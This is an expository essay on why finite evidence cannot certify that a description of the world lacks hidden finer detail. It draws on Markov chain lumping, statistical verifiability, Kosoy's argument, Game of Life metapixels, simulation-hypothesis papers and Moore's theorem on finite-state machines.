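# Why finite evidence cannot certify that a description of the world has no hidden refinements

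## Coarse descriptions, refinements and what it means to certify one

Every description of the world groups finer details together, and someone can always construct a more detailed description that fits the same observations. Therefore, no finite body of evidence can show that a given description is final.

A doctor who records a patient's temperature leaves out the motion of the molecules, and a chemist who tracks the molecules leaves out the quarks. Science already has the finer account in these cases, but the claim that finite evidence cannot rule out hidden refinements is about detail that nobody has found and perhaps nobody will. Vanessa Kosoy put the argument in this form in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), though most of the results that bear on it are older and come from probability theory, statistics, computer science and physics.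 Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on what counts as a finer description and what it would take to show that none exists.

### States and coarse-grainings

A state space is the set of all possible states of a system under some description. For a die, it has six members. For a gas described molecule by molecule, each member specifies the position and momentum of every molecule. A coarse-graining is a map t that sends many detailed states to one less detailed state. For instance, a map that keeps only whether a die shows an odd or an even number has t(1) = t(3) = t(5) = odd. Such a map divides the detailed space into non-overlapping cells, one for each coarse state.

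A refinement is a more detailed description that yields the original one when its extra detail is ignored. One can always think of it as the original description plus an added variable. Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, prove this for divisions of a state space into cells and point out that the added variable need not be unique. For example, if a description gives the pressure and volume of an ideal gas, adding either the temperature or the number of molecules produces the same refinement.

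Most descriptions also include a rule for how things change. Suppose the detailed states evolve by a rule φ. The coarse description is self-contained if there is a rule ψ for the coarse states alone such that t(φ(x)) = ψ(t(x)) for every detailed state x. Moving the detailed system forward and then discarding the detail gives the same result as discarding the detail first and then applying the coarse rule. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, reserve the word "level" for coarse descriptions that meet this condition, at least approximately. When the condition fails, the next values of the coarse variables may seem to depend on their past values as well as their present ones, or may look random even though the detailed rule is deterministic.

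### A four-state example

Let a system have four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2. An observer sees only a letter: a1 and a2 both appear as A, and b1 and b2 both appear as B. At each step the system moves with these probabilities:

| From | to a1 | to a2 | to b1 | to b2 | Chance that the letter changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| a2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
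| b1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The detailed system is a Markov chain, so the probabilities of its next state depend only on its present state. The last column shows that the letters form a Markov chain too. From A the next letter is B with probability 0.2, whether the system is in a1 or a2, and from B it is A with probability 0.3. Someone who already knew the table could use the letters to work out the odds between a1 and a2. But a record of a million letters would contain no evidence that the numerals exist, because a system with only two states and no finer detail would produce records with exactly the same statistics.

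Kemeny and Snell (1976), in their textbook on finite Markov chains, call a chain lumpable with respect to a grouping if the grouped process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities however the chain starts. They prove that this happens exactly when all the detailed states in a group have the same total probability of moving into any given other group. The condition is necessary because the chain might start in any detailed state, so two states in a group with different totals would give different transition probabilities for the grouped process. It is sufficient because, when the totals agree, learning more about the detailed state from the past would not change the forecast of the next group.

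Whether a process stays Markov when its states are merged depends on the grouping as well as on the system. In Kemeny and Snell's example, each day in the Land of Oz is nice, rainy or snowy. Rain and snow can be merged into "bad weather" without loss, because a nice day follows either one with probability 1/4. Nice and snowy days cannot be merged in this way, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

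After a small change to the four-state system, the present letter is no longer enough to forecast the next one. Let a2 now move to a1, a2, b1 and b2 with probabilities 0.2, 0.55, 0.25 and 0, so that it leaves A with probability 0.25, while a1 still leaves with probability 0.2. Over a long run, the system leaves A on about 22.5 per cent of the steps that start there, and a two-state model with that figure would get the averages right. But it would miss the information that earlier letters carry about the hidden numeral, which now affects the next letter. After a long run of Bs, a system that has just entered A is in a2 with probability only 1/6, and the next letter is B with probability about 0.208. After a long run of As, these probabilities are about 0.58 and 0.229. An observer would need a few thousand occasions of each sort to tell such a small difference in forecasts from chance with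 any confidence.

Hidden detail can be useful for prediction even when the record has no memory. In a third set of rules for the same four states, the system always moves from a1 and b1 into A, and from a2 and b2 into B, landing on numeral 1 or 2 with equal probability each time. If the first numeral is also equally likely to be 1 or 2, the letters look exactly like tosses of a fair coin, with no memory. Yet anyone who could see the current numeral would know the next letter with certainty.

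Kemeny and Snell anticipate this possibility. The past can be irrelevant to a forecast because the detailed states in a group all have the same prospects, as in the table above. It can also be irrelevant because every possible past leaves the same probabilities over the detailed states, in which case the detail may matter a great deal without leaving any trace in the record. The first condition is called strong lumpability, and exact lumpability is a condition of the second kind. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) describes the two as opposite extremes. Atay and colleagues express the asymmetry in terms of information. The information that the present detail adds about the next coarse state is an upper bound on the memory in the coarse record, but the memory can be zero even when that information is not. In the coin-like system, the detail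 adds one bit per step and the memory is zero.

### When a coarse variable predicts as well as the whole record

Physicists routinely use coarse variables, mostly with success. A macrostate, for example, is specified by a few large-scale quantities such as pressure and temperature, and it covers an immense number of microstates, each a complete specification of every particle. Physicists could choose these quantities in many ways, and it is not obvious why any one choice should be special. Shalizi and Moore ask what makes some coarse variables better than others.

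Shalizi and Moore start from the history of observations. They put two histories in the same class, which they call a causal state, if and only if both give the same probabilities for everything the observer might see later. The causal states predict future observations as well as the entire history does, and they form the coarsest division of histories with that property (setting aside cases of probability zero). A coarse variable therefore predicts as well as the full record when its present value determines the system's causal state. Pressure, volume and temperature do this for an ideal gas near equilibrium, as does the letter in the original four-state system. In the altered system, the observer has to keep track of the probability of a2 given the earlier letters, in addition to the current letter.

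When the present value of a variable is not enough to predict what comes next, one can refine the description by adding another variable. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields applied to it before, an effect known as hysteresis. One can predict the response from that whole history, or measure the magnetization now and ignore the history. When a prediction depends on past values, it is therefore often a sign that the description is missing a variable.

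A coarse description can pass this test while leaving out almost all the microscopic detail. Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, where the internal energy is the only large-scale quantity that can still fluctuate. They calculate that specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, while specifying the microstate takes about 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Over time steps of a millisecond, about 87 per cent of the information in the internal energy helps predict its future values.

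This account cannot establish that a description is final, because it judges the description against the history of the chosen observables. That history can be a much poorer basis for prediction than the underlying detail. In the coin-like system, the record has no predictive structure left to extract, yet seeing the numeral would remove all uncertainty about the next letter. Shalizi and Moore also assume from the start that there are no hidden variables underneath the microstates. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to explain how thermodynamics relates to mechanics. But it is an assumption about where the detail stops, and the question here is whether evidence could ever support such a conclusion.

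### Predictive, out-of-range and idle refinements

Refinements vary greatly in their value to an observer. A predictive refinement improves predictions of observations that people are already making. For example, a photograph of a road shows where each car is, and knowing each car's speed as well makes it possible to predict much more accurately where the cars will be in a photograph taken a second later. Shalizi and Moore make the same point with a particle moving at constant velocity, where adding velocity to the description removes the memory that position alone leaves in the record. The numerals in the altered four-state system are a predictive refinement of the letters. So are the numerals in the coin-like system, although no analysis of that system's letters would suggest that the numerals exist.

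Other refinements make different predictions only under conditions that nobody has tested. For example, two drinking glasses may have the same shape, but one is made of ordinary glass and the other of heat-resistant glass. As long as people fill them only with cold water, "a glass" describes each of them as well as a finer description would. Boiling water may crack the ordinary one but not the heat-resistant one. The kind of glass is an out-of-range refinement while the water stays cold. The four-state system would have an out-of-range refinement if a2 left A with probability 0.2 at every temperature the observer has tried, but with probability 0.25 above some temperature she has not tried.

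An idle refinement changes no prediction about anything observable. Suppose each pound in a bank account had its own serial number, which never appeared on a statement and which the bank never used. The balance would be the same without the numbers. A less artificial example from physics is the nematic liquid crystal, whose rod-shaped molecules tend to line up. Physicists describe their average direction by a line called the director. Turning a molecule end to end changes nothing, so a description that put an arrowhead on one end of the line would have twice as many states and no more predictive power.

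These kinds of refinement are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory. A successful forecast can show that a refinement is predictive, but no comparable result can show that one is idle, because a distinction that seems idle may matter under conditions nobody has tried.

### What certifying requires

To certify something here means to establish it on finite evidence, without assuming in advance a limit on what may be hidden. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) makes the underlying idea precise. It starts with a set of possible worlds, the ones an inquirer takes seriously, and with pieces of information that rule some of those worlds out. A claim is verifiable if there is a method that never asserts anything false and that asserts the claim at some finite stage if and only if the claim is true. For example, someone who watches an unknown program run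 can verify that it will halt by waiting until it does, but she cannot verify that it will never halt, because however long she has waited, there are still possible worlds in which it halts later.

Whether a claim can be verified depends on which worlds are considered possible. Suppose the possible worlds are all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, and the claim is that every digit is zero. No finite run of zeros verifies this. But an inquirer who assumes that any 1 must appear within the first hundred digits can verify it by reading a hundred digits. The second half of the definition of "certify" excludes such assumptions, because an argument that assumes a limit on what is hidden does not establish that limit. The assumptions may still be sensible, and much of science relies on them.

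Supporting a claim is much easier than certifying it. A thousand zeros in a row support the claim that the sequence is all zeros, because the claim could have failed a thousand times and did not, and a reasonable person will usually believe it more strongly than before. Support comes in degrees, and a false claim can have it. The argument about refinements is compatible with a description having a great deal of support.

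A method can converge on the truth without certifying it. Suppose an inquirer conjectures "all zeros" until she sees a 1. She will be right from the start if the claim is true, and will drop it at some finite point if it is false. Genin and Kelly say that this method verifies the claim in the limit. It settles on the truth either way, but if the claim is true, she can never announce that it has settled. Shalizi and Moore report that, under mild statistical assumptions, some procedures converge in this sense on the correct causal states given enough data.

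Verification needs a looser standard when the data are random, because a sample rarely rules anything out completely. Genin and Kelly ask for methods that keep the chance of error below any chosen bound and that, when the claim is true, accept it with probability approaching one as the sample grows. By this standard, one can verify that a coin's probability of heads lies strictly between 0.49 and 0.51, but not that it is exactly 0.5, because other values lie arbitrarily close to 0.5. The claim that the letters in the four-state system have no memory is also a claim of exact equality. If a2 left A with probability 0.2 + ε, the past could shift the forecast from A by at most ε, and for a record of any given length, some values of ε are too small to detect.

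Even convergence is possible only if the truth eventually affects what the inquirer observes. With better data, the inquirer would in time detect the dependence on ε. But if the refinement is idle, or if it resembles the numerals of the coin-like system and the observer can record only letters, the observations have the same statistics whether or not the refinement exists, so no method can converge on the right answer in both cases.

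## The argument step by step, for physics and for programs

In her AXRP interview, Kosoy gave her version of the argument to explain an odd feature of the agents she had designed with her co-author Alexander Appel. Such an agent can become certain that the universe is running a particular program, but never that the universe is not running it. She said this is because the agent's description of the world can always have refinements.

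A person can describe the universe in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields (in current physics, particles are disturbances in such fields). An agent of Kosoy's kind starts with a hypothesis at one of these levels and looks for finer descriptions consistent with it, because a finer description may reveal a better way to get what it wants. This search has no end point, because the agent can never rule out that its current description is a coarse version of a finer one. In Kosoy's example, unknown structure beneath the quantum fields might encode a great many suffering people.

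Kosoy makes these remarks in a few sentences of a long conversation, and adds that this is how one thinks if one accepts her theory. The theory includes a formal version of the point, which uses an operation called the bridge transform. But the informal argument does not depend on the theory, and it is easier to judge when its premises are stated separately.

### The premises

Let D be a description of some system, and let r be a record of everything an observer has seen the system do. The argument then needs four premises:

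1. The observer's evidence is always a finite record r.
2. For any description D that fits r, there is a richer description D′ that gives r the same probability and that reduces to D, over the conditions tested so far, when one ignores its extra detail.
3. A record favours one description over another only if the record is more probable under it.
4. To certify that D is final, an observer needs a record that rules out every richer description, and she may not assume in advance that there are none.

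Premises 2 and 3 imply that r cannot favour D over D′, so by premises 1 and 4, nobody can certify D. Switching to D′ does not help, because premise 2 applies to any description that fits the record, so there is also a D″ that is related to D′ as D′ is to D.

There is a simple recipe for building D′. Suppose D has states s and a rule for how they change. Add a variable h, which is either 0 or 1 and never changes, and choose a condition that occurs nowhere in r, such as a temperature higher than any the observer has tried. As long as the condition is absent, s follows D's rule whatever the value of h. When the condition occurs, s still follows D's rule if h is 0 but follows some other rule if h is 1. This makes h an out-of-range refinement. To make it an idle one, let s follow D's rule under all conditions. In both cases P(r | D′) = P(r | D), and Bayes' theorem gives

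P(D | r) / P(D′ | r) = [P(r | D) / P(r | D′)] × [P(D) / P(D′)] = P(D) / P(D′).

After a million observations, the observer's odds between the two descriptions are exactly what they were before she began.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute, but it matters less than it seems to. An infinite record would reveal any out-of-range refinement whose condition eventually occurred, but it would not reveal an idle refinement or the numerals in the coin-like system from the previous section.

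Premise 2 could fail if the observer ran out of untested conditions. An observer who has tried both positions of a light switch still has not tried it for the ten-thousandth time, during an eclipse, or after every possible sequence of earlier flicks. She can call her tests complete only if she assumes that such circumstances make no difference, and that means assuming a limit on what may be hidden.

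Some philosophers challenge premise 2 on different grounds, holding that a statement with no observable consequences has no content. On their view, D and an idle D′ are one description in two notations, like the line and the arrow that both represent the direction of a liquid crystal. If they are right, the argument can no longer use idle refinements, but it can still use out-of-range refinements, which have observable consequences that nobody has looked for yet.

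People who object to premise 3 usually appeal to simplicity. Most scientists would prefer D because D′ contains a variable that isn't needed to explain the record. That preference is part of the prior odds, P(D)/P(D′), which do not depend on the record.

Premise 3 also compares D with a single rival. The broader claim that some refinement exists covers many rivals, and evidence does bear on it, because a failed search counts against the refinements it would probably have found. Suppose an observer gives probability 0.5 to there being no finer layer, 0.3 to a layer her experiments would reveal nine times out of ten, and 0.2 to a layer they could not reveal. If she finds nothing, these probabilities become about 0.685, 0.041 and 0.274. The failed search has raised both the probability that her description is final and the probability that there is a layer her experiments could not reveal.

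Kosoy says that an agent cannot have "any level of certainty" that no refinement remains, which is a stronger claim than the informal argument supports. An observer with ordinary probabilities can be quite confident that none remains. The probability in this example is 0.685, and with different starting probabilities it could be 0.99. Kosoy's conclusion holds for her own agents because they have Knightian uncertainty, meaning they use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

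### A possible refinement and an actual one

Kosoy says that one can always have more and more refinements. This could mean that, for any description that fits the evidence, a finer layer may exist, or that a finer layer always does exist, so the layers never end. The argument supports only the first, weaker claim, which is all her conclusion about certainty requires.

After any run of zeros, the next digit could be a 1, but a 1 may never appear. Similarly, the universe may have a lowest level, and physicists may one day describe it correctly or may already have done so. Their description would then be final, but they could not certify that it was. Premise 2 is about descriptions that people can write down, so it does not imply that the variable h exists in the world.

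Kiefer (2023), in *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, reaches a similar conclusion about physics from a theorem of Kurt Gödel. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that has enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could generate, leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. Kiefer concludes that physicists will never be able to tell whether they have reached the final theory, unless space-time is discrete, or made up of smallest indivisible units. The refinement argument does not allow this exception, because physicists would first need to know that space-time is discrete at the lowest level, and this is itself a claim that nothing finer lies beneath.

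### Hume's problem and underdetermination

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of past cases can prove that the next case will be like them, because any argument from the past to the future already assumes that nature is uniform. An out-of-range refinement is a version of Hume's problem that includes a mechanism. The variable h is why a pattern that has held at every temperature so far would break down at a higher one.

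Idle refinements raise a separate problem. Suppose an observer had the complete record of every letter the coin-like system will ever produce. Hume's problem would not arise, because no letters would be left unobserved, but she still could not tell whether the numerals exist. The refinement argument therefore applies to what lies beneath the observations as well as to observations not yet made.

The other older problem is the underdetermination of theory by data, which philosophers associate with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. The same data can fit more than one theory, and in the usual examples the theories contradict each other. Tycho Brahe held that the Sun moves around the Earth while the other planets move around the Sun. His system could give the same apparent positions for the planets as that of Copernicus, in which the Earth moves, but an astronomer who wanted the truth had to choose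 between them. By contrast, someone who accepts D′ can keep using D under all the conditions anyone has tested, and the only disagreement is about whether there is anything more.

Critics often complain that philosophers who assert underdetermination seldom produce a serious alternative to a successful theory. The recipe with h produces an alternative to any theory, but a contrived one that no scientist would propose. It answers the complaint as a matter of logic and does little to make anyone doubt a particular theory.

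Kosoy's version adds a reason to care about detail that makes no difference to predictions. If unknown structure beneath the quantum fields contained suffering people, their suffering would matter to anyone who cares about suffering, even if it never affected an experiment. Hume and Duhem were concerned with what we may infer, but Kosoy's agents also have to decide what to do, and they may value things they never observe.

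### Programs and the machines that run them

The argument has a close parallel in computing. A program that sorts a list can run directly on a processor or on an interpreter, which is another program that reads the sorting program's instructions one by one and carries them out. The interpreter may itself run on a second interpreter, and so on. Each interpreter is a refinement in the sense of premise 2. A correct interpreter reproduces the effect of every instruction, so as long as the sorting program has access only to its own instructions and data, nothing it computes can depend on how many interpreters are running beneath it.

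The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, illustrates this. It runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step. These rules produce small patterns that travel across the grid. The best known is the glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

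Brice Due used such patterns to build the OTCA metapixel, a square of 2,048 by 2,048 cells that behaves like one giant cell. Moving patterns carry signals between neighbouring metapixels, and machinery inside each one counts how many neighbours are on and computes whether it should be on next. A grid of metapixels can therefore play the Game of Life, with each update taking 35,328 steps of the underlying game. A glider made of metapixels takes 141,312 underlying steps to move one metapixel diagonally.

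Metapixels can themselves be built out of metapixels. Each cell in the top game would then be 4,194,304 bottom-layer cells wide, and one step would take 1,248,067,584 bottom-layer steps. An observer in the top game who could see only which of its cells are on at each of its own steps would have the same record whether there were two layers beneath her, one or none. She also could not infer the rules of the lower layer from her own, because Due's metapixel can be set up to follow many other rules in which a cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many neighbours are on. A world with different laws from Conway's could therefore run on Conway's game.

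In the notation of the previous section, let φ be one step of the Game of Life, and let t be the map that sends each block of 2,048 by 2,048 cells to "on" or "off". Then t(φ³⁵³²⁸(x)) = φ(t(x)), where φ³⁵³²⁸ means 35,328 steps in a row. The coarse description is self-contained and has the same rule as the fine one. But the equation holds only if x consists of properly assembled metapixels. It fails for a block of random cells, which has no machinery to do the counting.

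### When a lower layer shows through

This restriction on x gives the observer in the top game a chance to detect the lower layer. If a stray glider drifted into a metapixel and damaged its machinery, she might see a cell turn on when the rules said it should stay off. She could also learn a great deal if she could send signals through the lower layer. In her game, influence can spread by at most one cell per step. In the same time, a glider in the lower layer with a clear path would travel 8,832 of that layer's cells diagonally, the width of more than four metapixels.

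Emulation usually takes extra time, so a program may detect an emulator by timing its own operations against an outside clock. But if the emulator provides the program's only clock, it can slow that clock to hide the delay.

Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, worked out how physicists might detect a lower layer. Physicists already calculate the behaviour of quarks in regions a few femtometres across by replacing continuous space-time with a grid of points (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton). Beane and colleagues supposed that our whole universe runs on a cubic grid of this kind, and that its makers used the method that needs the least computation, without the corrections that physicists now add to reduce the errors a grid causes.

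A cubic grid has preferred directions. The grid spacing sets a maximum energy for a particle, and a smaller spacing means a higher maximum. Near that maximum, the relation between a particle's energy and its momentum depends on its direction of travel relative to the grid. At low energies the direction makes almost no difference, because the particle's wavelength spans a huge number of grid points.

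The most energetic particles observed are cosmic rays, which reach the Earth from space. Their numbers fall off at very high energies. A grid that permits energies up to this fall-off must have a spacing of no more than about 10⁻¹² femtometres, which corresponds to an energy of about 10¹¹ GeV. If the grid caused the fall-off, the highest-energy rays would arrive more often from some directions than from others, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

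Physicists have another explanation for the fall-off, however. Protons with that much energy lose some of it when they collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. If the grid is much finer than 10⁻¹² femtometres, these collisions remove the particles that would have revealed it. Other measurements are less sensitive. Beane and colleagues compared two ways of determining the strength of electromagnetism and reached only about 4 × 10⁸ GeV. A grid corresponding to 10⁸ GeV would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by around 10⁻²⁶ electronvolts, far too little to observe.

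Their proposal shows that particular hypotheses about a lower layer can be tested. It is much less useful for showing that no such layer exists, because a failure to find the cubic pattern would only put an upper limit on the spacing. Beane and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections physicists routinely use would hide much of the effect. They argue that discovery always remains possible in principle because simulators with finite resources must use a spacing greater than zero, but this assumes that the simulators use a grid and have finite resources. Even a positive result would leave questions open. Beane and colleagues note that a background field with a preferred direction could also make space look different in different directions. A grid might also be part of nature, without anyone having built it.

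### Universes that simulate universes

The Game of Life is one example. Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, gives general conditions under which one universe can simulate another. He models a universe as a computer and its surroundings, which together change in discrete steps according to a fixed rule. The computer's memory can grow without limit. Wolpert assumes that some program can calculate the simulated universe's state at any future time from its initial state, and that the simulating universe's computer can run any program, given the right starting conditions.

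From these assumptions, Wolpert proves that the second universe can simulate the first. Some program calculates the first universe's future, and the second universe contains a computer that can run any program, including that one. So every universe whose future a program can calculate has a possible lower layer. Wolpert concludes that if ours is such a universe, no experiment can rule out that everything we measure is the output of a program.

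Wolpert also proves that a universe can simulate itself if it meets slightly stricter versions of both conditions. For any future time, there is a program that will eventually output the complete state of the universe at that time, including the state of the computer running it. The proof uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to write programs that can use their own code. This avoids an endless regress in which the computer has to simulate itself simulating itself.

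The program can only finish after the moment it predicts, though. Suppose it finished by that moment. The computer's memory at that moment, n, would have to contain a complete description of the universe, which consists of the surroundings, w, and the memory, n. So n would equal an encoding of w and n together, which is impossible because such an encoding is longer than n.

Wolpert argues from this result that we might be a simulation on a computer that we ourselves run, and that no test could show which copy we are. Two universes might also each simulate the other, in which case there would be no lowest layer to find. But his definition of simulation requires only that the computer end up with a correct description of the state at the chosen time. As Wolpert points out, a computer could meet this definition by doing nothing until that time and then recording what it observes of its surroundings.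 He discusses ways to exclude such cases, but a correct final output does not by itself show that the people it describes lived through anything inside the computer.

His discussion of encryption bears more directly on refinements. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. If someone simulated a universe this way and then lost the key, the simulation would still be accurate and life inside it would seem normal, but the computer's contents would look like random noise to the people running it. So a lower layer need not resemble the world it supports, and someone who inspected every detail of the lower layer might still, in practice, be unable to find the upper one.

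Wolpert also shows that no general procedure can take the program that calculates a universe's future and determine whether that universe can simulate itself. A universe might simulate itself accurately only up to some future date, and its inhabitants could never rule this out. That would be an out-of-range refinement in which the untested condition is a date. *A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) goes further, conjecturing that the problem of proving our universe is a simulation is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it.

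All of this depends on assumptions that Wolpert does not claim our universe satisfies. He also does not estimate how likely we are to be in a simulation, and he points out that we cannot get an estimate by treating all the candidate universes as equally likely. There are infinitely many candidates, even counting only those that a program can calculate, and no probability distribution gives every member of an infinite list the same probability.

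### Does undecidability rule out a simulated universe?

If our universe did something that no program could calculate, Wolpert's result would not apply to it. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that the universe does such a thing and therefore cannot be a simulation.

Faizal and colleagues treat a complete theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms, from which a computer could derive all the theory's consequences one by one. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements in the theory's language will have no proof. Faizal and colleagues take these to include facts about the physical world, such as the exact microstates of particular black holes. To cover them, they add a "truth predicate" to the theory, a label that picks out true statements no algorithm could list, and they hold that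 this predicate is realized in nature. They conclude that no simulation could reproduce all of physics, since every simulation is an algorithm.

In support, they cite proofs that certain questions in physics are undecidable. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every system of many interacting particles, whether it will settle into thermal equilibrium. They also appeal to J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can recognize truths that no algorithm can prove.

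Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, identifies the main gap in this reasoning. Undecidability limits what one can prove about a system, but it does not stop a computer from running it. His example is again the Game of Life. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out, yet a few lines of code will run any pattern correctly for as many steps as one likes. Similarly, a computer that simulates a universe has to produce each state from the one before, without having to prove where the universe will end up.

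The same gap affects the examples from physics. Whether a system will ever reach equilibrium is a question about unlimited time, but an experiment lasts for a limited time. Wolpert similarly argues that nobody can measure the properties at issue in physical questions that seem to require more than a computer can deliver. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, objects that Faizal and colleagues assume what they need to prove. She argues that nobody has ever measured a provably uncomputable quantity, and that assuming we can is logically equivalent to assuming that we are not in a simulation.

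Faizal and colleagues also misapply a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. The theorem concerns the Kolmogorov complexity of a string, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. It shows that a formal system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above a certain threshold. They take it to mean that every statement whose own complexity exceeds a threshold is undecidable. But "either S or not S" has a very short proof, however complex the statement S is.

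Their argument has defenders. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls the work important. A response in the same journal, *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument”*, describes the argument as extending the idea of Lucas and Penrose "from mind to world", so that reality itself contains truths that no algorithm can derive. Hossenfelder disputes this claim, and restating it does not supply the missing measurement.

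Even a successful version of the argument would not refute the refinement argument. It would show that no ordinary computer lies beneath physics, but a lower layer could be something other than a computer. Faizal and colleagues propose such a layer themselves. They add a truth predicate to the computable part of physics, which gives a richer description of the same world.

Earlier popular articles also wrongly announced that physicists had proved we do not live in a simulation, after a paper by Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin on the difficulty of simulating certain quantum systems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *Because you asked* that nobody had falsified the hypothesis and that it remains unfalsifiable. He is right about the bare claim that some computer runs our universe, but some more specific versions can be tested. For example, the hypothesis that the simulation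 uses a cubic grid with a given spacing makes predictions that could fail.

### Does the argument prove too much?

The recipe for D′ works for any theory and any untested condition, however absurd. Kosoy gives an example, although she uses it for another purpose. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera, so that every pixel goes black. The system might then consider the hypothesis that physics is normal when at least one pixel is lit, but that a constant of nature changes when all are dark. This hypothesis fits everything the system has observed. Kosoy considers it crazy because nothing in physics singles out that camera, and she thinks a well-designed agent should give it an extremely low probability.

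The refinement argument correctly implies that the system's record does not rule out this hypothesis. It does not imply that the hypothesis is a serious worry, and an argument that did would be a bad one. How much probability the hypothesis deserves depends on considerations other than fit with the record, and the refinement argument is compatible with using them.

A more careful form of the objection is that by this standard nobody can certify anything of interest, not even that the Sun will rise tomorrow, if certifying means making no assumptions about what may be hidden. That is correct, and anyone who rejects the refinement argument for this reason must reject Hume's as well. But the claim that a description is final is harder to check than a forecast, because tomorrow morning will show whether the Sun rises, while no future observation can show that a description is final. Someone can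 often establish the opposite claim, that a refinement exists, by finding one.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that nobody can prove we are not software, but he thinks it is a mistake to take the idea seriously. In his essay *It from Qubit* (2004), he argues that if our world were a program, we could not learn about the hardware from the program's behaviour, because computation is universal and the same program can run on very different machines. The real laws of physics would be those of the hardware, and we could never understand them. He argues that believing in such hardware means giving up on explanation, and that anyone willing to do that could just as well believe any myth.

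This is a strong reason not to believe in a particular unknowable layer. A scientist who explains a surprising result by saying that the simulation works that way has explained nothing, because she could have said the same about any other result. *The Slowdown Theorem* similarly concludes that the hypothesis of a simulated universe has no predictive power and can only account for results after the fact.

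But Deutsch's objection is about which theories are worth holding, and a layer that explains nothing to us could still exist. The refinement argument is about whether the evidence rules such a layer out. His standard is also hard to apply in advance, because we would have to know which layers can never be discovered. In the late nineteenth century, the physicist Ernst Mach dismissed atoms because nobody could observe them, and he considered them at best a convenient way to organize observations. By about 1910, Jean Perrin's measurements of tiny grains jostling in water had convinced most of the remaining doubters that atoms exist.

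## What tests and samples show about hidden states

The variable h in the recipe for D′ looks contrived, but an ordinary counter in a real device can do the same job. In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a machine that the experimenter knows nothing about beforehand.

### Moore's theorem

Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine receives an input, produces an output and moves to its next state. The present state and the input fully determine both the output and the next state. (In Moore's own version, the state alone determines the output, but the difference doesn't matter here.) The experimenter can learn about the machine only by feeding in a sequence of inputs and recording the outputs. She may also have several copies, all in the same starting state,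 and try a different sequence on each.

One can prove that for any machine S and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced exactly the same outputs, even though some further experiment would tell them apart from S.

No finite experiment can distinguish a finite machine S from every other finite machine. Let N be the number of inputs in the longest sequence the experimenter tried. Build a machine S′ by adding to S a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one with each input until it reaches N. S′ gives the same outputs as S for the first N inputs and different outputs after that. If S has n states, S′ needs at most n(N + 1), so it is also finite. S′ passes the whole experiment, although any sequence of N + 1 inputs would expose it. A longer experiment does not help, because the same construction works with a larger N. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains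 for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use this argument to explain why no finite set of tests can be complete.

If we ignore the counter, S′ reduces to S over every sequence the experimenter has tried. S′ is therefore an out-of-range refinement of S, and the untested condition is the passage of time. An alarm clock is an ordinary example of such a machine, since it is silent for hours and then rings.

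Moore asked for rivals that some experiment could distinguish from S, because indistinguishable ones are too easy to produce. Duplicating every state of S and letting the machine move between the duplicates gives an idle refinement.

### Lower limits without upper limits

Experiments can establish a minimum number of states for a machine. In Vaandrager and Melse's example, a turnstile is locked when someone first pushes the bar, but free when she pushes it after inserting a coin. The same input produced different outputs, so the turnstile must have been in a different state each time, and it has at least two states. In general, if a record contains k moments such that, for any two of them, the same inputs led to different outputs, the machine has at least k states. No later observation can overturn this, provided the machine is deterministic.

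By Moore's theorem, there is no matching upper limit. As Fields (2018) describes the result in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, finite observations can establish that a system has certain degrees of freedom (independent ways in which it can vary), but never that it has only those.

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby made a parallel point in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), published in the same year as Moore's work. He considers an experimenter who keeps a dated list of what she did to a box and what the box did next. Everything she can learn about the box comes from rearranging that list. In one of his examples, a box has two possible inputs and four possible outputs, and 17 entries are enough to fill in seven of the eight cells of a table that gives the next output for each combination. The eighth cell is for an output that appeared only at the beginning. None of the other seven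 cells leads back to that output, so if they are right, the experimenter would need a fresh copy of the box to fill in the eighth.

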